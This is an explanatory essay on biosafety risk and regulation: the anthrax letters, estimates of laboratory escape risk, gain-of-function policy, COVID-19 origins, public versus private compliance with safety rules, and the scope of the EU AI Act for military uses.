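Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids member states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty had to allow some work with pathogens, because testing an anthrax vaccine requires anthrax. But this makes the legality of most work depend on its purpose, which is hard for outsiders to judge. Negotiations to add inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft.

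Tons of dried anthrax must be for weapons, because no vaccine programme needs that much, but a few grams could be for defence or attack. Vaccine research can also require work that a weapons programme would do. To test whether a vaccine works against an airborne attack, researchers have to make an aerosol and expose animals to it. If they want to test it against a strain that an enemy is rumoured to have, somebody has to make the strain.

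In September 2001 The New York Times revealed three secret American projects of this kind. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without a fuse and filled with harmless bacteria. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same without being noticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered and that might resist the American vaccine. Government lawyers considered all three legal because their purpose was defensive. The bomblet's legality was the most doubtful, because a separate paragraph of Article I bans weapons designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes and makes no exception for protective work. The United States had not mentioned the projects in the yearly declarations that treaty members exchange. It would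 surely have treated a Russian or Iranian copy of the bomblet as evidence of a weapons programme.

Secret defensive research can add to the threat it is meant to counter, even if nothing escapes, because another country may mistake it for a weapons program. Ken Alibek, the former Soviet weapons official, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed America's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons was a fraud, which helped them justify their own work.

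### The anthrax letters

Two weeks after the newspaper's story, somebody in New Jersey mailed anthrax spores to news organisations, and later to two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which American defence laboratories used for testing vaccines.

The FBI spent years pursuing the wrong man, a former army scientist named Steven Hatfill, and in 2008 the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. By then investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at the army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had also helped the FBI analyse one of the letters. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone.

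Genetic evidence led investigators to a flask of spores in Ivins's care. Some of the bacteria in the letters carried four unusual mutations, and the flask contained all four. He had also worked alone in the laboratory on several nights before each mailing, and investigators believed he had given them a misleading sample. They suggested he wanted to rescue a troubled vaccine programme.

No court tested the case against Ivins, and there are serious doubts about parts of it. More than a hundred people had access to the flask or to spores taken from it, and the FBI eliminated the others by ordinary detective work. Investigators found no spores in Ivins's home or car and nothing that placed him at the postbox. Some of his colleagues thought he could not have dried that much anthrax unnoticed with the equipment he had. In 2011 a National Research Council committee, reviewing the science at the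 FBI's request, concluded that the science alone could not establish the source of the spores. The Government Accountability Office later criticised the statistics behind the genetic tests. The case is substantial but circumstantial, and the evidence that the spores descended from a defence laboratory's stock is stronger than the evidence that Ivins posted them.

If the FBI was right, a programme meant to protect Americans from anthrax supplied both the weapon and the attacker. Outside inspectors might not have stopped him, because he was an authorised user and an inventory would not show a few drops missing from a growing culture. Better vetting was more likely to stop him, since a panel of behavioural experts that reviewed his medical records found that his psychiatric history should have kept him from working with anthrax.

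The government responded to the letters by spending far more on biodefence. That may well have been worthwhile, since the attack had shown how badly prepared the country was. But the spending also put dangerous pathogens in more laboratories and gave more people access to them, which increased the number of insiders who could carry out an attack.

### Seventy percent or a tenth of one percent

People have tried to quantify this trade-off, most thoroughly for a laboratory in Kansas. The Department of Homeland Security wanted to replace the Plum Island laboratory with the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility, which would study foot-and-mouth disease and other animal infections on the mainland. In 2008, Kansas won the contest to host it with a site in cattle country, on a university campus in Manhattan, Kansas. By 2012 the projected cost was $1.14 billion, according to KCUR (2012).

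If the chance of an escape in any one year is *p*, the chance of getting through that year safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one escape is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The formula assumes that the years are independent and that *p* stays the same. But *p* may rise as parts of a building age, as Pirbright's clay pipes did.

Congress twice ordered the department to assess the risk, and each time barred it from committing construction money until independent experts had reviewed the result. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) reports both estimates. The 2010 assessment put the chance that escaped virus would start an outbreak during the laboratory's planned 50-year life at 70 percent, which is equivalent to about 2.4 percent a year, or one outbreak every 42 years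 on average. The 2012 assessment put the chance of a release over the same 50 years at about 0.11 percent, or one in 46,000 a year, so the estimated annual risk fell about a thousandfold in two years.

The drop is even more striking because the second figure had a broader scope and should have been larger. The first covered only the two most likely routes, contaminated objects and workers without respiratory protection, and counted only escapes that led to an outbreak. The second added up 142 possible events, including tornadoes, and counted any release, whether or not an animal caught the disease.

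Some of the fall may have been real. The architects were further along by 2012, and the committee thought their plans looked sound. It also praised the new assessment's methods as a great improvement, but it objected to the numbers that the department's contractors had fed into them. The contractors assumed, with little justification, that in at least one route the staff would make several times fewer mistakes than similar workers elsewhere. The National Research Council explained that they also treated each failure as independent of the others. If three barriers each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion. But if one power cut or one exhausted technician can defeat all three, the true figure could be closer to one in a thousand.

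The contractors had concluded that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times likelier to release the virus than the laboratory's ordinary work. Taken literally, their estimates implied that the staff and their equipment would let the virus out about once in a million years. Plum Island, which did the same work for the same government, had an escape within its first 25 years. The committee thought the contractors had exaggerated the risk from natural disasters and played down human error, and called the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects". It gave no figure of its own and stressed that a poor risk assessment does not prove that a building is unsafe. The Agriculture Department, which took over the project, formally opened the laboratory in 2023.

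### Setting losses against benefits

The 2010 assessment put the cost of an outbreak at $9 billion to $50 billion. If the risk of an outbreak is 2.4 percent a year, the expected loss (the long-run average) is about $210 million to $1.2 billion a year. If the risk of a release is one in 46,000 a year, the expected loss is about $200,000 to $1.1 million a year, even if every release caused an outbreak. A laboratory that costs more than a billion dollars to build would be easy to justify at the lower expected loss but hard to justify at the higher one.

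The benefit is harder to estimate, but a rough example shows how much the answer depends on the escape rate. Suppose that foot-and-mouth disease has a 1 percent chance each year of reaching the United States by some other route, and that the laboratory's tests and vaccines would halve the damage. The laboratory then saves, on average, half a percent of the cost of an outbreak each year, so it does more good than harm if its own chance of causing an equally bad outbreak is below half a percent a year. The first estimate of that chance is nearly five times this limit, while the revised estimate is more than 200 times below it. These inputs are invented, although 1 percent is not absurd given that the country has had no outbreak since 1929. The laboratory would still do more good than harm if the revised estimate were a hundred times too low. But the committee warned that multiplying several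 optimistic guesses together can shift a result by many orders of magnitude, so even that margin may not be enough.

The calculation also leaves out the laboratory's work on other diseases, including some that kill people, which adds to both the benefits and the risks. Most of the benefit would have come from a new laboratory anywhere, including on an island, so a fair test of the Kansas site would compare only the benefits of being on the mainland, such as being near universities and livestock experts, with the extra risk of being near livestock.

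### Making viruses more dangerous on purpose

If a cattle disease escapes from a lab, the worst outcome is expensive but limited. Gain-of-function research can involve viruses that might start a pandemic, so even a tiny chance of escape can be the largest factor in weighing its risks against its benefits.

The dispute became public in 2011, when Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. In nature the virus rarely passes from person to person, but the experiments showed that a handful of mutations might make it spread more readily.

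Supporters expect such work to help predict how viruses will evolve and to guide vaccines and treatments, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Some of this has happened. Public-health laboratories check new samples of bird flu against lists of worrying mutations, some of which come from experiments like these. Researchers also adapted the SARS virus to mice, because drugs and vaccines were hard to test without a small animal that fell properly ill.

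Critics accept that much laboratory work on viruses is useful but doubt that the riskiest experiments were needed. A mutation that helps one strain spread may do nothing in another, and countries collect too few samples from birds to catch a dangerous mutation in time. Scientists can often learn which parts of a virus matter by disabling them, or by working with fragments that can't reproduce. Supporters have a much better case with the mouse-adapted SARS virus than with the ferret flu, because the SARS virus had an immediate use.

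Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, published the best-known estimate of the risk in 2014. They started from American records of four infections among staff in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years of work with select agents at biosafety level 3, a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. They estimated that one infected worker would have a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting a pandemic if the virus spread easily. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each year. They put the expected deaths at between 2,000 and 1.4 million per laboratory-year. By the formula used for Kansas, ten such laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 10 percent chance of starting a pandemic.

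Fouchier replied that an average across ordinary laboratories was a poor guide to the risk at his. His staff wore respirators, worked with animals in sealed cabinets, had been vaccinated against H5N1 and would go into quarantine after an accident. The ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, and nobody knew whether the virus would spread between people. Allowing for all this, he calculated that his work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

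Fouchier was right that the average may not apply to his laboratory, and the range of 5 to 60 percent is a guess about viruses that have never infected anyone. But his own figure has the flaw that the committee found in Kansas, because it multiplies many small probabilities as if a single event could not defeat several precautions at once. CDC's bird-flu accident in 2014 happened in a well-equipped laboratory because a scientist was in a hurry. Later that year the government paused funding for the riskiest studies of influenza, SARS and MERS. A consulting firm that NIH hired to weigh the risks and benefits mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because it found too little good data on laboratory accidents to calculate absolute risks.

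### The influenza of 1977

The 1977 influenza pandemic almost certainly began with a virus that people had preserved. The virus was a strain of H1N1, a type that had disappeared twenty years earlier, and it spread through China and the Soviet Union and then the rest of the world. It mostly infected people under about 26, because older people had already been exposed to similar strains. The outbreak was mild for a pandemic, but estimates of the deaths go up to about 700,000.

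This strain was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. Flu viruses mutate constantly, so it would have changed a great deal if it had been passing between people or animals since then. A laboratory freezer is a much more plausible explanation than natural freezing, which some scientists have suggested.

How the virus got out is less certain. In 1978 the World Health Organization (WHO) thought a laboratory accident unlikely, but it relied on assurances from Soviet and Chinese scientists. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall, who reviewed the evidence in 2015, considered a vaccine trial more likely than a laboratory escape. A Chinese virologist had reportedly told an American colleague that thousands of recruits were exposed to live H1N1 in such a trial, and an outbreak of a related virus at an American army base in 1976 had given several countries a reason to work on vaccines. If a trial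 was the source, protective research caused a pandemic without a breach of containment. It did so without gain-of-function research, because enough people born since the virus disappeared lacked immunity for it to spread without being made more dangerous.

### Where COVID-19 came from

The origin of COVID-19 remains unknown. The early cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, and swabs from its stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, a state laboratory in the same city, collected and altered related coronaviruses, partly with American money, and did some of the work at modest biosafety levels. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market or shown that the institute had the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the pandemic.

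The scientific advisory group appointed by WHO concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favours SARS-CoV-2 having jumped to humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, and it found little support for deliberate manipulation. China had not provided the genetic sequences, details of the animals at the market or laboratory safety records that WHO had requested. Twenty-three of the group's original 27 members later restated the finding in Nature, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins*, and stressed that they would need more data to be certain.

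American officials now take the opposite position. The intelligence agencies were long divided. In 2023 four of them and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, as did the Energy Department with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA also came to favour a laboratory accident, with low confidence. In June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released nearly 400 pages of records under the heading *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Her office described the virus's "lab-leak origins" as fact and accused Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded research in Wuhan, of manipulating the agencies' assessments.

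The records support much less than that. The most important is a May 2020 report by analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a national laboratory in California. They found that the Wuhan institute had everything necessary for an accidental release of a modified virus, and gave "equal weight" to that possibility, the escape of a natural virus and natural emergence, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. The newsroom campaigns for disclosure and has pursued the laboratory theory for years, yet even it thought the press release went further than the documents. James Erdman, a CIA officer who worked on the review, testified in May that managers had altered or buried analysts' findings that favoured a leak, though he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. The CIA called his testimony dishonest. In November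 a retired officer was still disputing the government's reasons for withholding more records, according to Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*.

A laboratory accident is therefore a serious possibility, but nobody has established that one happened. It can't be counted as an accident caused by protective research, and China's secrecy has made it hard to rule out.

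### The American policy of July 2026

Nobody had to settle the origin of COVID-19 to decide that some experiments are too dangerous. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which carries out an order that President Trump signed in May 2025, ends federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes:

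- making an agent's effects more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatments or evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

It must also be capable of seriously harming society. The first item includes mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Natural defences might not recognise these microbes. Purely computational research is generally allowed.

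Earlier rules worked from lists of pathogens, while this one covers any biological agent. That closes a gap, since a new virus would not be on any list, but it makes the second condition very important. Microbiologists routinely breed resistant bacteria to learn how a drug might fail, and adapting the SARS virus to mice changed its host. Whether such work is banned depends on how somebody judges the possible harm to society. A footnote adds that any contribution to vaccines and drugs should be weighed against that harm, which is hard to reconcile with the opening statement that such research should not happen "in any circumstance".

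Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, said the policy could prove "too permissive" or "too restrictive" depending on how officials apply it, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage research on infectious disease generally. The paused projects give her view some support. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that about half of the 40 projects halted in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH told researchers in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the projects would stay paused until it set its own requirements.

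Research that might, but won't necessarily, produce one of the seven outcomes goes to a single "independent third-party review body". This improves on the 2017 rules, under which the agency paying for a project decided whether to send it for special review, and sent very few. The body will publish its members' names, declare that they have no conflicts of interest and report every year. It may also audit up to a quarter of cases where scientists certify that their work raises no concern.

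The body is less independent than the labels "independent" and "third-party" suggest. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and it only makes recommendations. The agency that wants the research still decides whether to pay for it. This falls short of external regulation, and Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly proposed a separate agency to provide that.

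The policy covers government laboratories. Its definition of a research institution includes government agencies, and its definition of a lead scientist includes staff at federal laboratories and at those that contractors run for the government. Agencies are to write the rules into every grant and contract, and the main penalties are losing a grant and up to five years without federal life-sciences money. These penalties are a serious threat to a university, but a federal laboratory funded from its department's own budget has no grant to lose. Its department would have to punish itself, which the health department declined to do when it had the power to fine laboratories for mishandling select agents.

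Heads of agencies can also ask for an expedited review of work that responds to a declared emergency or is "critical to national security". They must consult the White House science office and the national security adviser, and believe that the benefits exceed the risks. The review body then has 30 days or less instead of the usual 90. The text only speeds up the review and doesn't let the body approve banned research. But by the time the body gets the request, the agency has already judged the benefits and consulted senior officials, and the annual report can leave out anything that might compromise national security. In practice, this could become a national security exemption without any change to the text. Foreign governments would also see secret, hurried work on altered pathogens for national security, and the treaty gives them no way to check that it is defensive.

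Private laboratories have the largest exemption. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent controls, and is warned that refusing could count against it if it later seeks a grant or contract. A university that takes federal money must look for dangerous gain-of-function work funded by others and report it each year, but the policy only encourages it to stop that work. So a scientist who loses a federal grant for a banned experiment could in principle move it to a privately funded laboratory and continue it there. Ordinary workplace law would still apply, as would the select agent rules if the pathogen was on their list, but neither is a general ban on making a pathogen more dangerous.

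The gap exists because the policy works through conditions on federal funding. A president can set those without asking Congress, but needs a statute to forbid a private experiment, according to the policy's first footnote. NIH's proposed biosafety rules have the same limit because they are also a condition of funding, according to NIH (2026). For now, an interagency group is to study what to do about private research.

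## Do public facilities break safety rules more often than private ones?

The American ban on dangerous gain-of-function research covers government laboratories but not private ones that take no federal money. How much this gap matters depends partly on whether private laboratories are less careful than public ones. We can't tell from famous accidents, because nobody investigates the laboratories that didn't have one. The best data on public and private facilities that do the same work under the same law come from American power plants, hospitals and water utilities.

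### Why an agency might break more rules

The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued in *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977) that even a good agency may fail at a task that "requires that one government agency modify the behavior of another". An agency that dislikes a rule often has allies in the legislature who will excuse it from complying. For example, in 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, from finishing the Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish, and the next year Congress exempted the dam.

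Nearly forty years after the essay, two other political scientists, David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2015), tested the idea on thousands of facilities. They assume that a manager obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the expected cost of breaking it. In symbols, the manager complies if

C < p × F + L

where C is the cost of complying, p the chance of a penalty that survives appeal, F the size of the penalty, and L any further loss, such as customers or investors who leave.

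Konisky and Teodoro assume that F and the price of equipment are the same for everyone. But C is higher for a public agency, because its manager has to persuade politicians to find the money, while a private utility can usually recover the cost from its customers. An agency also has less to fear from breaking the rule. It wins more of its appeals, which lowers p, and it has few competitors that could take its customers, which lowers L.

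Regulators also have reasons to go easy on government agencies. A violation does the same harm whoever commits it, but an agency is harder to punish than a company. The regulator may lose on appeal, may depend on the agency's services, and may sympathise with fellow public servants. A fine also falls on the public that the regulator is supposed to protect. And the regulator can't credibly threaten to shut the agency down, since EPA could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

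### What the records show

Konisky and Teodoro used EPA records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They left out utilities that served fewer than 10,000 people. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the utilities.

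They then estimated how much public ownership changed the number of violations, other things being equal. For air pollution, they compared facilities of the same kind and size class, in the same state and year, with similar records of violations and inspections, and in counties with similar incomes and populations. For water, they also allowed for the source of the supply and whether the system was new.

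| Violation | Average | Extra at public facilities | Extra relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any air violation in a year | 11% of facilities | 1 percentage point | 9% |
| High-priority air violation in a year | 5% of facilities | 1 percentage point | 20% |
| Water: health violations per year | 0.15 | 0.02 | 14% |
| Water: monitoring violations per year | 0.69 | 0.18 | 29% |

Indiana University's press release, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, gave only the relative figures, which sound much worse than the absolute ones. A typical public waterworks would commit one more health violation than a private one about every fifty years, and one more monitoring violation (such as a missed test or a late report) every five or six years. These differences are statistically significant but small. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air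 analysis to every kind of large polluter, public facilities still looked slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to mixing very different facilities, though it could also mean that the effect exists only in some industries.

The evidence on penalties is weaker. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the air rules were about 5 percentage points, or 20 percent, less likely to be fined than private violators. They were also about 1 percent less likely to receive any sanction, and public waterworks were 3 percent less likely to face formal enforcement, but neither difference was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro still count the waterworks result as evidence of leniency, partly because their data cover nearly every large utility in the country. That argument is weak because chance affects even a complete four-year record.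 The fines are therefore the main evidence that regulators treat public facilities more leniently.

In one study of water pollution, the answer depended on the type of public facility. The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson compared 728 private facilities with 1,787 government-owned ones in six states between 1997 and early 2016. Their University of Kansas paper, *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, reports that municipal sewage works exceeded their pollution limits more often than private facilities did, but were more diligent about reporting. Other government facilities, including hospitals and power plants, exceeded their limits less often than private ones, whereas Konisky and Teodoro had found the reverse for air pollution.

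Municipal sewage works also faced enforcement more often than private facilities. This may not contradict the finding on fines, because a plant with more violations gives regulators more occasions to act, and Konisky and Teodoro measured the chance of a penalty once a facility had broken a rule. More surprisingly, government facilities committed fewer violations after regulators acted, while Earnhart and Jacobson could detect no change at private ones. Konisky and Teodoro had expected penalties to work less well on agencies. The result is evidence against the view that enforcement against governments is pointless, but it doesn't show that companies ignore regulators, since a company that already fears a fine may have little left to improve after it receives one.

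### Old pipes, hard jobs and missing tests

Public facilities may break more rules because they have harder jobs. A city's sewage works has to treat whatever comes down the sewers, while a factory has much more control over its own waste. Earnhart and Jacobson think forces beyond the managers' control affect how often sewage works exceed their limits. Comparing only power plants and hospitals reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a public hospital is often the provider of last resort.

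Fu, Liu and Swallow, in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020), analysed more than two million drinking-water violations. Before adjusting for place and year, they found that public systems each exceeded a contamination limit about one more time every 100 years than private ones. When they compared systems in the same municipality and year, the difference fell to one every 300 years. About two-thirds of the apparent effect of public ownership therefore came from where and when the systems operated.

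Missed tests may explain part of the remaining gap. Private systems committed more monitoring and reporting violations, about one extra per system every ten years, and Fu and colleagues found that many had failed to submit a required sample. Skipped tests can leave contamination undetected, so the private systems' contamination record may look better than it should. Konisky and Teodoro found more monitoring violations at public utilities, but they studied only larger utilities, whereas Fu's data include campgrounds and petrol stations with their own wells. Fu's estimates for systems serving more than 50,000 people point in the same direction as Konisky and Teodoro's, but the pattern is no longer clear in comparisons within municipalities.

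Tracking the same systems before and after a change of owner is a better test of whether old equipment explains the violations. Sorensen Montoya (2024), in *Privatization and Quality*, studied municipal water systems in four states that towns had sold to private companies, and compared them with similar systems that stayed public. She estimates that a sale led to about 1.4 fewer violations, in a sample where the average was 1.17, and lowered an index of regulated contaminants by 20 percent. The improvement can't be explained by the sold systems having been newer to begin with. Better paperwork is also an unlikely explanation, because contamination fell too. However, the buyer may bring money and engineers that the town didn't have, so the study can't separate the effect of ownership from that of a bigger budget. Private systems also tended to charge more.

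The difficulty of raising public money is part of Konisky and Teodoro's theory, so tight budgets are not really a rival explanation. Budgets still matter when choosing a remedy, because a fine doesn't settle a dispute about who should pay, like the one over Pirbright's drains. Konisky said in the press release that privatisation could bring its own problems, such as less accountability, and that public agencies might instead need more help and stronger incentives to comply.

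### Counting escaped pathogens

No comparable study exists for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Researchers have compiled lists of accidents, but the lists lack most of the information needed to compare public and private laboratories.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents, including deliberate attacks. It gives the place and type of programme for each, but not the owner. Judging by the place names, about 20 of the accidents happened at sites run by national governments and roughly 15 at American state universities, while about 15 have no known site. The public share depends heavily on whether state universities count as part of the government. Plum Island alone accounts for several of the entries.

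*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found reports of 309 infected laboratory workers and students, eight of whom died, and of 16 escapes, about ten of them at laboratories that governments ran or shared. In by far the largest escape, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant in 2019 and released *Brucella* bacteria that infected 10,528 people. The plant belonged to a state-controlled company, so it could count as public or private.

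Government laboratories accounted for ten of the 16 escapes, but their accident rate also depends on how many laboratories or workers they have, or how many hours they spend with live pathogens. Nobody knows what share of the world's work with dangerous pathogens governments do. If they do three-quarters of it, ten escapes out of 16 would be a better record than the private one.

Some figures allow a rough estimate of how often laboratory workers are infected. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, American laboratories reported 11 infections with select agents between 2004 and 2010, and 10,639 workers had approval to handle these agents in 2010. If the workforce was about that size throughout, there was roughly one reported infection for every 7,000 worker-years. The figures don't separate public laboratories from private ones,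 and many approved workers may rarely have handled a pathogen.

Dividing by the amount of work still doesn't help if one group reports more of its accidents than the other. An invented example shows how the safer group can come out looking worse:

| | Public laboratories | Private laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Worker-years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accidents | 10 | 20 |
| Share reported | 90% | 30% |
| Accidents on record | 9 | 6 |

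The public laboratories here are twice as safe as the private ones but have 50% more recorded accidents. This happens whenever the difference in reporting is larger than the difference in safety. If the public laboratories also did three times as much work, they would have 27 recorded accidents and the private laboratories would have six. Adjusting for the extra work would bring the public figure back down to nine per 1,000 worker-years, which is still misleadingly high because public laboratories report more of their accidents.

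Canada shows how much reporting can affect the number of recorded laboratory infections. Blacksell and colleagues found three infections there in 22 years of published reports. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in six years. The number rose because of a new law, not because laboratories had become more dangerous. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins* explains that the law authorised the government to collect reports of such incidents. A country that passes such a law will look less safe than a neighbour that doesn't.

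Uneven reporting and disclosure also make civilian public laboratories look worse than private ones within the United States. Reporting to NIH about work with modified DNA has been sporadic, while laboratories that hold select agents face strict rules and probably report most incidents, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019). Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders demand records from federal agencies and state universities, but generally not from companies. Manheim and Lewis took many of their cases from the Sunshine Project, a campaign group that used these laws to obtain universities' accident records from 2003 to 2006.

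Military secrecy keeps some accidents off the lists of known accidents. The American biological weapons programme had 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, but the total became public only when researchers went through its medical records decades later. Other countries' weapons programmes presumably had similar accidents that remain secret. The lists therefore probably overstate the share of accidents at open public laboratories and understate the share at secret ones. Nobody knows which error is larger.

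### Private disasters, and what carries over

Companies have caused some of the worst industrial accidents on record. In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. In 2010, a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. Companies also cheat, and Konisky and Teodoro begin their summary, *Compared to private firms, government agencies are more likely to violate regulations* (2015), with one example, the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The pressure to make a profit gives a private manager a reason to skimp on safety that a public manager may not have.

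Privately owned facilities can also suffer from weak regulation. A private company ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011. The government inspectors belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so they had the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission.

These disasters don't refute Konisky and Teodoro, who compared ordinary violations at similar facilities. But a facility that commits slightly more routine violations, such as missed water tests, isn't necessarily more likely to have a catastrophe such as a nuclear accident. The public facilities they studied were also overwhelmingly local, and the federal government owned only 137 of more than 4,300.

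Weapons plants are the hardest to judge because they have no private counterparts. Even the companies that ran them, such as Rockwell at Rocky Flats, worked for the government. The argument about political protection probably applies more strongly to a bomb factory than to a town's waterworks, since no regulator could replace the factory and it had powerful supporters in Congress. The argument about money applies less well, because Congress was far more willing to pay for bombs than voters are to pay for water pipes.

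The evidence on pathogens indicates that the select agent programme penalises government facilities more leniently than private ones, but it does not establish whether they have more accidents. Data on air-pollution fines suggest that other regulators are also lenient towards government facilities. Whether this leniency leads to more infections is unknown.

Evidence about artificial intelligence is even scarcer. Private companies build nearly all frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), and armed forces keep many of their uses of AI secret. Outsiders couldn't count the accidents on both sides, let alone the hours of use. Data on power plants and waterworks can't show whether a defence ministry would run an AI system less carefully than a company, but they give some reason to expect that a regulator would be slower to fine the ministry. If a law required only companies to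 report AI accidents, the companies' record would look worse than the government's even if the companies were safer.

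## How far do AI laws bind governments?

The broadest AI law in force, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, applies to governments as well as companies. A city council that uses AI to decide who gets housing benefit has much the same duties as a bank that uses it to decide who gets a loan. But the Act does not cover military or intelligence uses of AI, and most other AI rules are also weaker where government use could do the most harm.

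### What "exclusively" means

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that assesses asylum claims or weighs evidence in criminal cases, so some of its strictest requirements apply to work that only governments do. The penalties are lighter for public bodies. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An EU institution can be fined at most €1.5 million, and each member state decides whether, and how much, to fine its own public authorities.

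Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as somebody sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, whoever uses it. Target-recognition software that a private company runs for an army is outside the Act, but AI that a defence ministry uses to mark exams in a school for soldiers' children is probably covered. The word "exclusively" means that a single civilian use is enough to bring a system under the Act, though "in so far" means that the same system can be covered for one use and excluded for another.

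Suppose a company builds a face-recognition system for an army, which uses it only to identify people approaching a base. Neither the company nor the army has any duties under the EU AI Act. If the police then borrow the system for a weekend to look for pickpockets at a football match, they do take on duties. Under *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, a military system comes within the Act when somebody uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily, and whoever does so should make sure that it complies.

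Scanning a live crowd for faces is banned except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to stop an imminent attack, or to trace suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list, which does not include pickpocketing. Even then, the police normally need advance approval from a judge or another independent authority. If they run the system over recorded footage after the match, the use is legal but classed as high-risk, so they will eventually need evidence of the system's accuracy and people to check the faces it identifies. They may struggle to get that evidence, because the manufacturer had no reason to prepare it. The army can keep using the system as before.

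If the company had sold the system to both customers from the start, it would have had to make the system comply with the Act, although the army's own use would still be exempt. An army can also buy software made for the police, alter it and use it without having to comply with the Act.

### Why Europe left armies out

The official defence of the exclusion is that regulating armies is not the EU's job. Under its founding treaty, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and the recital adds that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. This is a good explanation of why the EU did not write safety rules for the excluded systems, but it doesn't explain why nobody else has to. The Act does not require member states to adopt their own. International law limits whom an army may attack, and many states have agreed to check that new weapons are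 legal, but that law contains very little about how to test software.

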